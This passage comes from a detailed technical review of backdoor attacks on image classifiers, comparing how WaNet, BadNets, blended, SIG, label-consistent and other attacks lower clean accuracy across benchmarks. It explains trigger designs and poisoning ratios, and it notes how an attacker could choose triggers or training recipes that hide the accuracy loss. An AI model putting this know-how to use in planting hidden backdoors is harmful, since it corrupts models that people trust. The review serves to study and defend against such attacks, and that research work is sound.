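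The GTSRB baseline also changes from 99.31% in the all-to-one table to 99.52% in the all-to-all table, although a network without a backdoor has no target class and should be the same in both. With the higher baseline, WaNet's all-to-one drop on GTSRB is 0.55 points instead of 0.34. With the lower one, its all-to-all drop of 0.13 points becomes a gain of 0.08. On CelebA, the unexplained 79.77% in WaNet's text would turn the 0.15-point drop into a gain of 0.63.

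*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reuses WaNet's 70/10/20 split on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and lists an accuracy difference of 49.22% for the satellite photographs in EuroSAT. That number is the gap between the seen and unseen parts of the dataset, both measured on backdoored models, so it is not a drop from a clean baseline.

### Both attacks beside a clean network

The most useful figures come from a paper on defences, *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering* (2022), in which Do, Harikumar and colleagues trained new networks using Nguyen and Tran's released code for both attacks and the original settings. They also report results for a benign network on each dataset, and for three simpler attacks of their own at the same 10% poisoning ratio, one a variant of BadNets and two variants of the blended attack, each with several triggers instead of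 one. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with drops in percentage points in brackets.

| Dataset | Clean baseline | WaNet | Input-aware | Range of drops for the three simpler attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.56 | 99.48 (0.08) | 99.47 (0.09) | −0.05 to 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.82 | 94.32 (0.50) | 94.58 (0.24) | −0.33 to 0.13 |
| GTSRB | 99.72 | 99.12 (0.60) | 98.90 (0.82) | 0.38 to 0.54 |
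| CelebA | 79.12 | 78.48 (0.64) | 78.18 (0.94) | −0.29 to 0.37 |

All eight drops for WaNet and the input-aware attack are below one point, so the common claim holds here, though all eight are above zero. Do and colleagues describe this as "little or no decrease in clean accuracy", which is fair for MNIST but generous for GTSRB. On GTSRB, the input-aware network's accuracy is 0.82 points lower than the benign network's, and it misclassifies about 139 of the 12,630 test images, nearly four times the benign network's 35 or so.

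It is less certain how much of that comes from the backdoor. All five backdoored GTSRB networks score at least 0.38 points below the benign one, which could mean that backdoors noticeably reduce accuracy on this dataset or that the benign network did unusually well. Its 99.72% is higher than both GTSRB baselines that Wang and colleagues report. Against the lower of those, the input-aware drop would be 0.41 points and WaNet's 0.19. The training settings are also described only for the attacks, so the benign networks may have been trained slightly differently, and there is only one benign network per dataset.

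The results agree more closely on CIFAR-10. WaNet's mean accuracy over eight warps is 0.46 points below the baseline of Wang and colleagues and 0.40 below that of Do and colleagues, and the re-run gives a drop of 0.50. For the input-aware attack, the original 94.65% is 0.23 and 0.17 points below the same two baselines, and the re-run gives a drop of 0.24. Half a point for WaNet and a quarter of a point for the input-aware attack are reasonable estimates for this recipe. WaNet's drop is several times the spread across its eight warps, so variation among the backdoored networks is unlikely to explain it, but each baseline is a single run.

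### What the extra modes do to clean accuracy

BadNets trains the classifier on clean and triggered images. The noise and cross-trigger modes add distorted images with correct labels, which could plausibly raise or lower clean accuracy.

Triggered images could lower clean accuracy by taking the place of plain ones. This effect is probably small, at least in the input-aware attack, because the algorithm chooses at random whether to add a trigger each time an image comes up. Over about 600 passes through the data, each image appears on average about 480 times in plain form, 60 times with its own trigger and the target label, and 60 times with another image's trigger. No image is lost altogether, as it would be if the attacker had overwritten part of the dataset. But the network has a harder task than a BadNets network because it has to tell the right trigger from thousands of similar wrong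 ones, and whatever capacity that takes is no longer available for ordinary images.

The extra images could also raise clean accuracy. Training on altered copies with correct labels, known as data augmentation, is a standard way to improve a classifier, and both papers already use random crops and rotations for that purpose. WaNet's noise mode is close to a further augmentation with small random distortions. Nguyen and Tran note that the warp can leave a circular sign not quite round or bend the edge of a sign, and that real signs sometimes look like this too, though rarely in GTSRB. A network that had learned to treat any bent sign as triggered would misclassify these real signs. Noise mode may also prevent this error by training the network to ignore most distortions.

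If augmentation does raise clean accuracy, comparing a backdoored network with an ordinary clean one understates the drop caused by the backdoor. Suppose noise mode alone would raise a network's accuracy from 94.8% to 95.1%, and the backdoor would then lower it to 94.4%. The measured drop would be 0.4 points, but the backdoor would have lowered accuracy by 0.7. Separating the two effects would require a network trained with noise mode and no attack mode, and neither paper includes one.

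Both papers test the attack without its extra mode. Nguyen and Tran report "similar clean and attack accuracy" without noise mode. Without cross-trigger mode, they report that performance on clean and triggered images is the same, but cross-trigger accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls to around 10%, as expected if every image with any trigger were classified as the target class. They give no clean-accuracy figures for either experiment. The results rule out a large effect in either direction, but not an effect of half a percentage point, the size that matters here.

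They also varied the probabilities of attack mode and cross-trigger mode on CIFAR-10, one at a time, from 2.5% to 50%. Raising the share of cross-trigger images increases cross-trigger accuracy from 80% to 93%, and they describe the method as stable, with high accuracy on all three tests. With cross-trigger mode at 50% and attack mode at its usual 10%, only 40% of the training images are plain. If clean accuracy holds up there, the normal settings must leave plenty of plain images. But the evidence is a plot whose axis runs from 80% to 100%, where a drop of half a point would be hard to see.

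One ablation did destroy clean accuracy. When Nguyen and Tran kept cross-trigger mode but removed the diversity loss, the generator produced the same pattern for every image. The network then had to assign the same triggered image to the target class in attack mode and to its true class in cross-trigger mode. Training failed to converge, and accuracy on all three tests, including the clean one, stayed at 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. The paper doesn't explain why contradictory labels on a fifth of the images should stop the network from learning the other four-fifths, and the reason isn't obvious. Removing cross-trigger mode as well eliminates the contradiction, and the network trains normally as an ordinary BadNets model.

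Nguyen and Tran varied the strength of WaNet's warp and the size of its grid. Images with a very weak warp are hard to tell from mislabelled ones, as were images with the faintest Hello Kitty blends of Chen and colleagues. Clean accuracy fell with those blends, but it stayed stable across all of Nguyen and Tran's settings, and only the attack success rate dropped. They reason that the triggered images are a minority, so the network treats them as mislabelled data and mostly ignores them.

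That can't be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues' triggered images were a far smaller minority. The difference may lie in how often the network is trained with the correct label for each image. In the face-recognition experiments, a poisoned photograph always had the wrong label. If WaNet redraws its modes on every pass, as the input-aware algorithm does, an image with the wrong label in one pass has the correct label in about nine out of ten passes, so the network learns the correct one. The stricter scoring in the face experiments may also account for some of the gap.

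The re-runs by Do and colleagues give a rough check on whether the extra modes help overall. On CIFAR-10, GTSRB and CelebA, WaNet and the input-aware attack both have larger drops than any of the three simpler attacks, which have no extra mode. On MNIST the five attacks are too close to rank. Any benefit from augmentation is therefore too small to offset whatever else in these attacks lowers clean accuracy. The comparison can't isolate the cause, because the triggers differ as well as the modes, and Do and colleagues wrote the code for the simpler attacks themselves.

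## BackdoorBench and TrojanZoo: many attacks under one protocol

The original papers use different datasets, networks and training recipes, so a larger drop for one attack may not be due to its trigger. A benchmark removes most of these differences by running many attacks through the same code. Wu and colleagues name TrojanZoo, by Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), as the benchmark most similar to BackdoorBench. TrojanZoo has eight attacks and 14 defences, and its analyses cover trigger size, trigger transparency and data complexity. BackdoorBench looks more at the poisoning ratio and the number of classes. Wu and colleagues compare the two benchmarks' code and analyses, but not their accuracy figures.

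BackdoorBench supports the one-point claim much less than most of the attacks' own papers do. With 10% of the training images poisoned, most of the drops on CIFAR-10 exceed one point, and some exceed three. The backdoor itself causes part of this, but much of it seems to come from the choice of trigger and from stopping training too early.

### Two editions and their clean baselines

In the first edition of BackdoorBench (2022), Wu and colleagues ran eight attacks on five networks and four datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet), at poisoning ratios of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%. They scored each backdoored network without a defence and after each of nine defences, for a total of 8,000 results. The 2024 edition kept the datasets and ratios, changed most of the networks, and tested 12 attacks against 16 defences. It reports 11,492 pairs of attack and defence, where a full grid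 would have 15,360. Some of the missing pairs probably involve clean-label attacks, which can't poison more images than the target class contains.

Both editions use only basic training settings. The table gives the clean baselines in per cent.

| Edition and network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, PreAct-ResNet18 | 93.90 | 70.51 | 98.46 | 57.28 |
| 2022, VGG-19 | 91.38 | 60.21 | 95.84 | 46.13 |
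| 2022, DenseNet-161 | 86.82 | 57.57 | 92.49 | 51.73 |
| 2022, MobileNetV3-Large | 84.44 | 50.73 | 93.99 | 38.78 |
| 2022, EfficientNet-B3 | 64.69 | 48.92 | 87.39 | 41.08 |
| 2024, PreAct-ResNet18 | 93.65 | 70.97 | 98.11 | 57.81 |
| 2024, VGG19-BN | 92.09 | 66.48 | 98.01 | 44.94 |
| 2024, ConvNeXt-tiny | 92.4 | 73.46 | 97.60 | 66.11 |
| 2024, ViT-B/16 | 96.56 | 84.59 | 98.84 | 76.98 |

PreAct-ResNet18 appears in both the 2022 and 2024 editions, but its baseline differs between them by 0.25 to 0.53 points, lower in 2024 on two datasets and higher on the other two. Subtracting a 2022 attack result from a 2024 baseline can therefore misstate the accuracy drop by about half a point.

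Some of the 2022 baselines are very weak. EfficientNet-B3 gets only 64.69% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 29 points less than PreAct-ResNet18. Wu and colleagues attribute the low scores to training from scratch without extra tricks. The comparison is even-handed in that every network gets the same training, but that training clearly suits some networks better than others.

The attacks include two not yet described, both of which poison the training data and change labels. The low-frequency attack (LF) adds a smooth pattern to the whole image. It takes a perturbation that fools a clean network on many images and filters out the fine detail, which would make the trigger easy to detect. The sample-specific backdoor attack (SSBA) uses a neural network to hide a string of text in the image, and the resulting changes differ from one image to the next.

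The BadNets trigger is a 3-by-3-pixel white square in the bottom right corner. The blended attack blends in a Hello Kitty image at α = 0.2, the ratio Chen and colleagues used at test time and much stronger than the Hello Kitty blends they used in training. Every attack is all-to-one and targets the first class in the dataset, which is airplanes on CIFAR-10.

BackdoorBench doesn't tune the attacks to each network. It uses the settings that the original papers recommend. Where a paper recommends none, Wu and colleagues looked for a value that roughly reproduced the published results in one set-up, and used it in all the others. They argue that this is fairer than tuning everything, and it certainly takes less work. But an attacker who wanted a small drop in clean accuracy would tune the attack, so the reported drops may be larger than a careful attacker would face.

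### Six attacks on CIFAR-10

The 2024 edition shows its attack results as plots, so the most precise printed figures come from 2022. Wu, Chen and colleagues list every CIFAR-10 result in the *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”*. The table gives the clean accuracy of PreAct-ResNet18 without any defence, in per cent, with the drop from the 93.90% baseline in brackets. The last column gives the attack success rate at the highest and lowest of the four ratios.

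| Attack | 10% poisoned | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | Attack success rate, 10% and 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.32 (2.58) | 92.64 (1.26) | 93.14 (0.76) | 93.76 (0.14) | 95.03 and 50.06 |
| Blended | 93.47 (0.43) | 93.67 (0.23) | 93.76 (0.14) | 93.68 (0.22) | 99.92 and 93.30 |
| LF | 93.19 (0.71) | 93.35 (0.55) | 93.56 (0.34) | 93.85 (0.05) | 99.28 and 75.09 |
| SSBA | 92.88 (1.02) | 93.27 (0.63) | 93.43 (0.47) | 93.41 (0.49) | 97.86 and 35.67 |
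| Input-aware | 90.67 (3.23) | 91.52 (2.38) | 91.74 (2.16) | 90.66 (3.24) | 98.26 and 56.06 |
| WaNet | 91.25 (2.65) | 91.76 (2.14) | 90.65 (3.25) | 91.27 (2.63) | 89.73 and 1.12 |

Thirteen of the 24 drops are below one point. At the 10% ratio, which most attack papers use, only the blended attack and LF stay below it. SSBA misses by two hundredths of a point, and would pass easily against the 2024 baseline. (The benchmark's two clean-label attacks lose more than nine points at this ratio, for a reason of their own.)

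All 13 small drops are among the 16 results for data-poisoning attacks. None of the eight results for the input-aware and WaNet attacks is a small drop.

The smaller drops at low poisoning ratios often come with a weaker backdoor. At 0.5%, BadNets lowers clean accuracy by 0.14 points, but the trigger works on only half of the images. At 0.1%, the drops are 0.29 points for BadNets and 0.01 for SSBA, but the attack success rates are 1.23% and 1.62%, so neither attack produces a working backdoor. Among results with an attack success rate of at least 90%, seven of 11 drops are below one point.

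The blended attack is the exception. It still succeeds 93.30% of the time at a ratio of 0.5%, and its drop stays below half a point at every ratio tested. That includes 10%, a much harsher test than any by Chen and colleagues, who never poisoned more than about 0.2% of their images. The small drop also helps rule out the loss of clean training images as an explanation for the larger drops. If BackdoorBench overwrites the images it poisons, a 10% ratio removes 5,000 clean images under either the blended attack or BadNets, so their loss can hardly account for more than about 0.4 of the 2.58 points that BadNets loses.

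The drop depends most clearly on the poisoning ratio for BadNets. Halving the ratio from 10% to 5% roughly halves the drop, from 2.58 to 1.26 points. In Seddik and Seddik's formula, the loss shrinks with the square of the poisoned fraction, which would predict a drop of about 0.65 points at 5%. This is only one pair of training runs, but it suggests that the cancellation between classes in their idealised case doesn't fully carry over to this network.

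### The white square in the corner

BadNets, the oldest and most visible of these triggers, oddly reduces clean accuracy more than a faint cartoon does. Do and colleagues, who also poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, found drops of at most 0.13 points for their BadNets variant and two blended ones. Something about BackdoorBench's version of BadNets seems to cause the larger drop.

The drop in clean accuracy depends largely on the size of the square. Wu and colleagues re-ran the attack with squares from one to five pixels wide. They don't give the poisoning ratio for these runs, but the 3-by-3 result for PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 exactly matches their result at a 10% ratio, so the ratio is probably 10% throughout. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent, with the drop in brackets.

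| Square | PreAct-ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Attack success rate | VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | PreAct-ResNet18, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 88.81 (5.09) | 64.61 | 85.79 (5.59) | 95.97 (2.49) |
| 2 × 2 | 90.20 (3.70) | 90.23 | 87.26 (4.12) | 96.83 (1.63) |
| 3 × 3 | 91.32 (2.58) | 95.03 | 88.75 (2.63) | 97.56 (0.90) |
| 4 × 4 | 92.12 (1.78) | 96.94 | 89.50 (1.88) | 97.31 (1.15) |
| 5 × 5 | 93.24 (0.66) | 97.87 | 89.87 (1.51) | 97.85 (0.61) |

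The attack success rate is for PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. In that setting, widening the square from one pixel to five reduces the clean-accuracy drop from 5.09 points to 0.66 and makes the backdoor more reliable. The face-recognition experiments showed the same pattern with the faintest Hello Kitty. The likely reason in both cases is that when the trigger is very small or faint, the network learns from nearly ordinary images with wrong labels.

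Augmentation could hide the trigger. The 2022 paper lists augmentation among the tricks it leaves out. In the 2024 edition, however, Wu and colleagues note that networks learn the BadNets images more slowly than clean ones, unlike the poisoned images of other attacks, and suggest that the patch is too small to survive "the sample augmentation during the training process". So training seems to have included some augmentation, at least by then.

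Suppose the random crop was the usual kind for CIFAR-10, which adds a four-pixel border on every side and then cuts out a random window of the original size. The window can start at any of nine positions in each direction. A single-pixel trigger in the corner stays in view for five of the nine, so it survives in both directions only 25 times out of 81. In the other 69% of cases, the network would train on an ordinary picture of a dog or a truck with the label "airplane". The same calculation gives 56% for a 2-by-2 square, 40% for 3 by 3, 21% for 4 by 4, and zero for 5 by 5, where at least one white pixel always remains. The measured drops in clean accuracy shrink in almost the same proportion. A trigger that covers the whole image, like a blended cartoon, would not have this problem.

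Another possible cause is that many photographs have white backgrounds, so some clean images already contain the trigger. Gu and colleagues checked that the corner they used was dark in every MNIST digit, but it is not dark in every CIFAR-10 image. The network may label a clean picture with a white corner "airplane", which counts as an error. Adding the square to such a picture changes nothing, so the network may also still recognise the triggered version correctly. This fits the results quite well, since with a 3 by 3 square, 95.03% of triggered images go to the target class, 4.67% to their true class and almost none to any other class.

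The vision transformer's result favours the white-background explanation. For that network, Wu and colleagues add the square first and then enlarge the image sevenfold, so the square becomes 21 by 21 pixels. If the random window comes after the enlargement, a shift of four pixels can't remove the square, yet BadNets still lowers the transformer's clean accuracy by 1.98 points. Both effects may occur in the smaller networks, and the benchmark has no experiment that separates them.

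In either case, the attacker could avoid most of the drop by choosing a trigger that survives cropping and rarely occurs in natural images. The 2.58-point drop is a fair measurement for this white square, but a poor estimate of how much clean accuracy a patch trigger has to lose.

### Input-aware and WaNet before and after fine-tuning

At the 10% ratio, the input-aware attack lowers the clean accuracy of PreAct-ResNet18 by 3.23 points and WaNet lowers it by 2.65. Do and colleagues, who used Nguyen and Tran's code and settings, measured drops of 0.24 and 0.50 points, respectively.

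The supplement's tables also give results after each defence. The simplest defence is fine-tuning, in which the defender trains the backdoored network a little more on clean images, here 5% of the training set. Fine-tuning restores most of the lost accuracy, bringing the input-aware network to 93.12% and the WaNet network to 93.48%.

The results at lower poisoning ratios are inconsistent with the explanation that the backdoor reduced accuracy and removing it restored the loss. The 10% results are consistent with it, because fine-tuning removes most of the backdoor at that ratio. The table gives Wu and colleagues' figures for PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

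| Attack and ratio | Clean accuracy before | After fine-tuning | Attack success rate before | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-aware, 10% | 90.67 | 93.12 | 98.26 | 1.72 |
| Input-aware, 5% | 91.52 | 93.12 | 90.20 | 89.34 |
| Input-aware, 1% | 91.74 | 93.14 | 79.18 | 77.68 |
| Input-aware, 0.5% | 90.66 | 93.22 | 56.06 | 75.64 |
| WaNet, 10% | 91.25 | 93.48 | 89.73 | 17.10 |
| WaNet, 5% | 91.76 | 93.47 | 85.50 | 31.32 |
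| WaNet, 1% | 90.65 | 93.61 | 12.63 | 0.68 |
| WaNet, 0.5% | 91.27 | 93.99 | 1.12 | 0.76 |

In the input-aware network at 5% poisoning, fine-tuning raises clean accuracy by 1.60 points and leaves the backdoor almost untouched. At 0.5%, it raises clean accuracy by 2.56 points and makes the backdoor stronger. Because the accuracy loss disappears while the backdoor remains, the backdoor can't have caused it.

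With WaNet at a 0.5% poisoning ratio, the attack success rate is only 1.12%, so the network has no working backdoor. Its clean accuracy still drops by 2.63 points, practically the same as at 10%. The noise mode can't explain the drop either. BackdoorBench keeps two noise images for every poisoned one, as Nguyen and Tran did, so only about 1.5% of the images are warped at this ratio.

More likely, these networks were undertrained. Networks usually begin training with a large step size and finish with a small one, which lets the weights settle and often adds several points of accuracy. For the data-poisoning attacks, BackdoorBench shrinks the step size smoothly over 100 epochs. For WaNet and the input-aware classifier, the supplement lists cuts at epochs 100, 200, 300 and 400, which suits the roughly 600 epochs of the original input-aware training. But its general setting for CIFAR-10 is 100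 epochs. If that setting covers these two attacks, training stops just as the first cut is due, before the weights can settle. Fine-tuning uses the smooth schedule, so it would supply the missing training at small step sizes.

Fine-tuning on 2,500 images lowers clean accuracy in all 16 results for BadNets, blended, LF and SSBA at these four ratios, by between 0.05 and 1.42 points. A drop is expected when a network that has finished training is trained further on a small part of the data. Fine-tuning raises accuracy in all eight results for input-aware and WaNet, the two attacks whose training schedule was unfinished.

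After fine-tuning, the remaining drop is 0.68 to 0.78 points for input-aware and at most 0.43 for WaNet. The input-aware figures at 5%, 1% and 0.5% are the most relevant, because only those networks have a backdoor that still works most of the time. Even these figures probably overstate the accuracy lost to the backdoor, because fine-tuning somewhat lowers the accuracy of networks that don't need it. The lower figures from Do and colleagues seem about right, and the drops of 3.23 and 2.65 points should not be used as evidence of how much these attacks reduce accuracy.

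The same doubt applies to an observation in the 2024 edition. Wu and colleagues measured how sharply a network's error rises when its weights change slightly, and found an unusually sharp rise on clean images for WaNet. They take this to suggest that a backdoor can also affect how a network learns clean images. That may be right, but a network whose training had not converged could show the same rise, so the observation is weak evidence without a comparison to a clean network trained on WaNet's schedule.

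Undertraining also makes defences look better than they are. The 2024 edition scores a defence by how far it reduces the attack success rate, minus any drop in clean accuracy, and ignores gains in clean accuracy. Suppose a defence would lower the clean accuracy of a fully trained WaNet network by one point, but happens to complete the training of this undertrained one. Clean accuracy then rises overall, so the defence's score includes no penalty.

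### How the drop varies by network

The next table gives the drop in points for each network on CIFAR-10, at the 10% ratio and then at 1%. Wu and colleagues tested the vision transformer, ViT-B/16, only at 10% and list no results for LF or WaNet on that network.

| Network | BadNets | Blended | LF | SSBA | Input-aware | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18 | 2.58 / 0.76 | 0.43 / 0.14 | 0.71 / 0.34 | 1.02 / 0.47 | 3.23 / 2.16 | 2.65 / 3.25 |
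| VGG-19 | 2.02 / 0.93 | 1.21 / 0.91 | 2.44 / 1.17 | 1.90 / 1.42 | 13.69 / 1.91 | 2.95 / 1.39 |
| DenseNet-161 | 2.49 / 0.52 | 0.45 / 0.17 | 2.50 / 0.32 | 2.64 / 0.51 | 2.36 / 2.61 | 2.21 / 1.09 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 1.99 / −0.02 | 1.01 / 0.47 | 1.71 / 1.36 | 2.60 / 1.16 | 7.09 / 3.64 | 6.44 / 3.58 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 7.21 / 11.56 | −0.42 / 3.12 | 7.74 / 9.99 | 8.93 / 5.27 | −5.32 / 8.89 | −7.04 / −8.38 |
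| ViT-B/16 | 1.98 | 0.09 | – | 0.26 | 4.46 | – |

The EfficientNet-B3 row is not a reliable measure of how backdoors affect clean accuracy. At the 1% poisoning ratio, its BadNets network scores 53.13%, 11.56 points below the baseline, with an attack success rate of 3.80%. At 5%, its WaNet network scores 75.39%, 10.70 points above the baseline, with an attack success rate of 6.54%. Neither network has a working backdoor, so something else must explain the 22-point gap between their clean accuracies. Perhaps EfficientNet-B3 trains well with the constant step size that hurts WaNet elsewhere.

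In the first four rows, three of the 24 drops are below one point at the 10% ratio, compared with 12 of 24 at 1%. Those 12 are less impressive than they seem because the trigger works on more than 90% of images in only one of them, the blended attack on PreAct-ResNet18. In three others, it works on fewer than 20% (BadNets and SSBA on DenseNet-161, and BadNets on MobileNetV3-Large).

At the 10% ratio, LF and SSBA lower clean accuracy by 0.71 and 1.02 points on PreAct-ResNet18, but by 1.71 to 2.64 points on VGG-19, DenseNet-161 and MobileNetV3-Large. These three networks also have lower baselines. The larger drops could be due to limited capacity, since Manoj and Blum's argument would suggest that a network that does poorly on the ordinary task has less spare capacity for a second one. They could as easily be due to training, because only MobileNetV3-Large of the three is a compact design and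 the low baselines come at least partly from the training recipe. The blended attack again causes the smallest drop, at most 1.21 points on any of the four networks.

The 13.69-point drop for the input-aware attack on VGG-19, the largest in the benchmark's main table, looks like the result of a failed run. Wu and colleagues trained VGG-19 again with the default setting when they varied how much of the image the input-aware trigger may cover. This time clean accuracy was 88.48% instead of 77.69%, a drop of only 2.90 points. The four other settings gave between 88.54% and 89.11%. The poisoning ratio in these runs was probably also 10%.

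On MobileNetV3-Large, input-aware and WaNet lose 7.09 and 6.44 points at the 10% ratio, and fine-tuning recovers only 0.85 and 2.40 of them. But fine-tuning lowers the accuracy of the other MobileNetV3-Large networks (BadNets, blended, LF and SSBA) by four points or more, so even a small gain is a sign that the original training was incomplete. On DenseNet-161, the fine-tuned WaNet network reaches 87.52%, which is higher than the clean baseline.

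Unlike the other networks, the vision transformer had already been trained on ImageNet before Wu and colleagues trained it on poisoned CIFAR-10 images. Its clean-accuracy drops at the 10% ratio, 0.09 points for blended and 0.26 for SSBA, are the smallest for those attacks excluding EfficientNet-B3, and both backdoors work on more than 97% of images. A pretrained network already recognises most everyday objects, so it may learn a backdoor more easily. The transformer also has a different design and takes larger images, so comparing it with the other networks can't show whether pretraining explains the small drops.

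The input-aware attack lowers the transformer's clean accuracy by 4.46 points, but the training schedule is again the likely cause. Anti-backdoor learning is a defence that trains a network on the poisoned data, sets aside the images it learns unusually fast, and then makes the network unlearn them. It fails to remove the input-aware backdoor from the transformer, where the backdoor still works on 93.21% of images. The resulting network has a clean accuracy of 96.70%, slightly above the 96.56% baseline. The blended and SSBA networks reach 96.88% and 96.78% under the same defence, with their backdoors also intact. With the same training, then, input-aware is within 0.2 points of the other two attacks, and none of the three shows a drop.

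### Traffic signs and the larger datasets

The supplement reports clean accuracy on GTSRB only for the runs that vary trigger size. With the default settings, BadNets lowers the accuracy of PreAct-ResNet18 from 98.46% to 97.56%, a drop of 0.90 points that increases the number of misread signs by about 58%. The input-aware attack lowers it to 97.23%, a drop of 1.23 points.

Wu and colleagues tried five trigger sizes for each attack. For the input-aware attack on PreAct-ResNet18, the drop in clean accuracy shrinks steadily from 1.23 points to 0.20 as the trigger covers more of the image. A wider white square has a similar effect, but the pattern doesn't hold elsewhere. On CIFAR-10, a larger trigger makes no consistent difference. On GTSRB with VGG-19, all five input-aware networks exceed the clean baseline of 95.84%, and the one with the smallest trigger exceeds it by the most, 1.67 points.

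A gain of that size is almost certainly due to differences in training. The baseline is a plain VGG-19 trained with the benchmark's basic recipe, while the input-aware networks are trained on their own schedule with extra, correctly labelled images. This difference favours the attacker here, although it had the opposite effect on CIFAR-10. An attacker who runs the training can deliberately use a better recipe than the user would expect, so that the improvement hides the accuracy lost to the backdoor.

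Across both attacks, both networks and all five sizes, 15 of the 20 drops on GTSRB are below one point. Seven of these are negative, all on VGG-19, which has the weaker baseline.

On GTSRB, the target class is too small to affect average clean accuracy much. In several of the supplement's GTSRB runs, a defence damages the network so badly that it assigns every image to the target class, leaving clean accuracy at 0.48%. The target class therefore makes up 0.48% of the test set, or about 60 images, so a backdoored network could misclassify all of them and lose less than half a percentage point.

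For CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the two papers print clean baselines but show the backdoored networks' accuracy only in scatter plots. The axis runs from 0 to 100%, so a one-point drop is about the width of a marker. Wu and colleagues publish the individual scores on BackdoorBench's online leaderboard.

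## Clean-label attacks and the loss of a whole class

The two clean-label attacks in BackdoorBench (SIG and the label-consistent attack) lower the clean accuracy of PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 by more than nine points at a 10% poisoning ratio, but by at most 0.61 points at 5%. No other attack on this network shows such an abrupt change, probably because these attacks poison only images from the target class, and a 10% ratio uses all of them.

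In a clean-label attack, the poisoned images keep their correct labels, so the network is less likely to learn the trigger. If a dog with a white square is labelled "airplane", only the square predicts the label, but if the square is on a real airplane, the network can learn the label from the wings and ignore the square. To compensate, the attacker can poison a large share of the class or make the poisoned images hard to recognise.

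### A wave over the target class

Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, poisoned a large share. Their attack, now known as SIG, adds a faint signal to the whole image. For traffic signs the signal is a sine wave:

*v*(*i*, *j*) = Δ sin(2π*jf* / *m*)

Here *i* and *j* are the pixel's row and column, *m* is the width of the image, *f* is the number of waves across it, and Δ is the height of the wave in brightness levels. They used *f* = 6 and Δ = 20, which gives six pale vertical stripes and changes no pixel by more than 20 levels out of 255. For handwritten digits, which have plain dark backgrounds, they used a ramp that brightens slowly from left to right.

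The poisoned share α is a fraction of the target class, so it looks much larger than the poisoning ratios in other papers. On MNIST, α went up to 0.4, about 4% of the whole training set. The clean baseline's accuracy was 99%, and every backdoored network stayed above 97%. The traffic-sign experiments used the 16 largest classes of GTSRB and a small network, LeNet-5, with a clean baseline of about 98%. At α = 0.2, about 1.25% of the training set, accuracy was above 95% on every class.

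These figures show a drop of at most about two points on MNIST and three on GTSRB, so they neither support nor contradict the one-point claim. The GTSRB result is still useful because it covers each class separately, including the target. The backdoor in that experiment was fairly weak, with best attack success rates of 78% to 93% for four target signs, averaged over only the seven classes that were easiest to fool.

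Barni and colleagues also warn against making α too large. The network would then rely on the signal and fail to learn what the target class looks like, so it would perform worse on ordinary images. They want the signal to be sufficient for the network to choose the target class, but not necessary.

### Correct labels on difficult images

Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, first tried the BadNets corner pattern on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images. Even with a quarter of the target class poisoned, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten target classes.

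They then made the poisoned images harder to classify before adding the trigger. One method uses a generative network, which turns a list of numbers into a picture. They find the numbers that best reproduce an airplane and those that best reproduce, say, a frog, and generate a picture from a point a fifth of the way from the airplane to the frog. The other method, which worked better, searches for the small change to the image that most confuses a separately trained classifier:

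*x*_adv = the *x′* that maximises Loss(*x′*, *y*), subject to ‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ ε

The label *y* stays correct. The attack uses ε = 300 for the total (Euclidean) size of the change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a change of that size spread evenly would alter each by about five levels out of 255. The image still looks like an airplane to a person, but the trigger is now easier for the network to learn than the airplane's own features. With 75 poisoned images, this attack succeeded more than half the time for half the target classes.

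In a short paragraph on clean accuracy, Turner and colleagues report no apparent effect from poisoning between 0.4% and 100% of one class. Test accuracy was 92% when they trained with augmentation and 87% without. They give no separate clean baseline, and because the figures are rounded to whole points, a drop of half a point could easily go unnoticed.

They report one exception, when they poisoned the entire target class. The network then misclassified every ordinary test image of that class because it relied completely on the trigger. They don't give the resulting accuracy, but losing one class in ten would lower a network's accuracy from 92% to about 83%.

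A measurement from an attack with 300 poisoned automobiles helps explain why smaller attacks don't cause the loss of a whole class. The network's loss (a measure of how wrong its answers are) on those 300 images with the trigger removed stayed high throughout training. So the network relied on the trigger for the poisoned automobiles, but it could still learn what an automobile looks like from the 4,700 clean ones.

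### Every airplane with a trigger

Airplanes, the target class in BackdoorBench, make up 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so a clean-label attack that poisons 10% of the training set poisons every airplane. Wu and colleagues note that these attacks must poison fewer images than the target class contains, but at 10% the two numbers are equal. At 5%, half of the airplanes remain clean.

If the result of Turner and colleagues applies here, a network trained at the 10% ratio should misclassify all 1,000 airplanes in the test set. If the clean network is about as accurate on airplanes as on the other classes, accuracy would fall by 9.39 points, from 93.90% to 84.51%. Under the same assumptions, any network's accuracy would fall to nine tenths of its clean baseline.

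The table compares that prediction with the clean accuracies that Wu and colleagues measured at the 10% ratio. Accuracies are in per cent, and the brackets give the drops in percentage points.

| Network | Clean baseline | Predicted | Label-consistent | SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18 | 93.90 | 84.51 | 84.59 (9.31) | 84.48 (9.42) |
| VGG-19 | 91.38 | 82.24 | 82.21 (9.17) | 81.69 (9.69) |
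| DenseNet-161 | 86.82 | 78.14 | 78.68 (8.14) | 78.63 (8.19) |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 84.44 | 76.00 | 75.53 (8.91) | 77.13 (7.31) |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 64.69 | 58.22 | 62.09 (2.60) | 58.14 (6.55) |
| ViT-B/16 | 96.56 | 86.90 | 86.87 (9.69) | 87.01 (9.55) |

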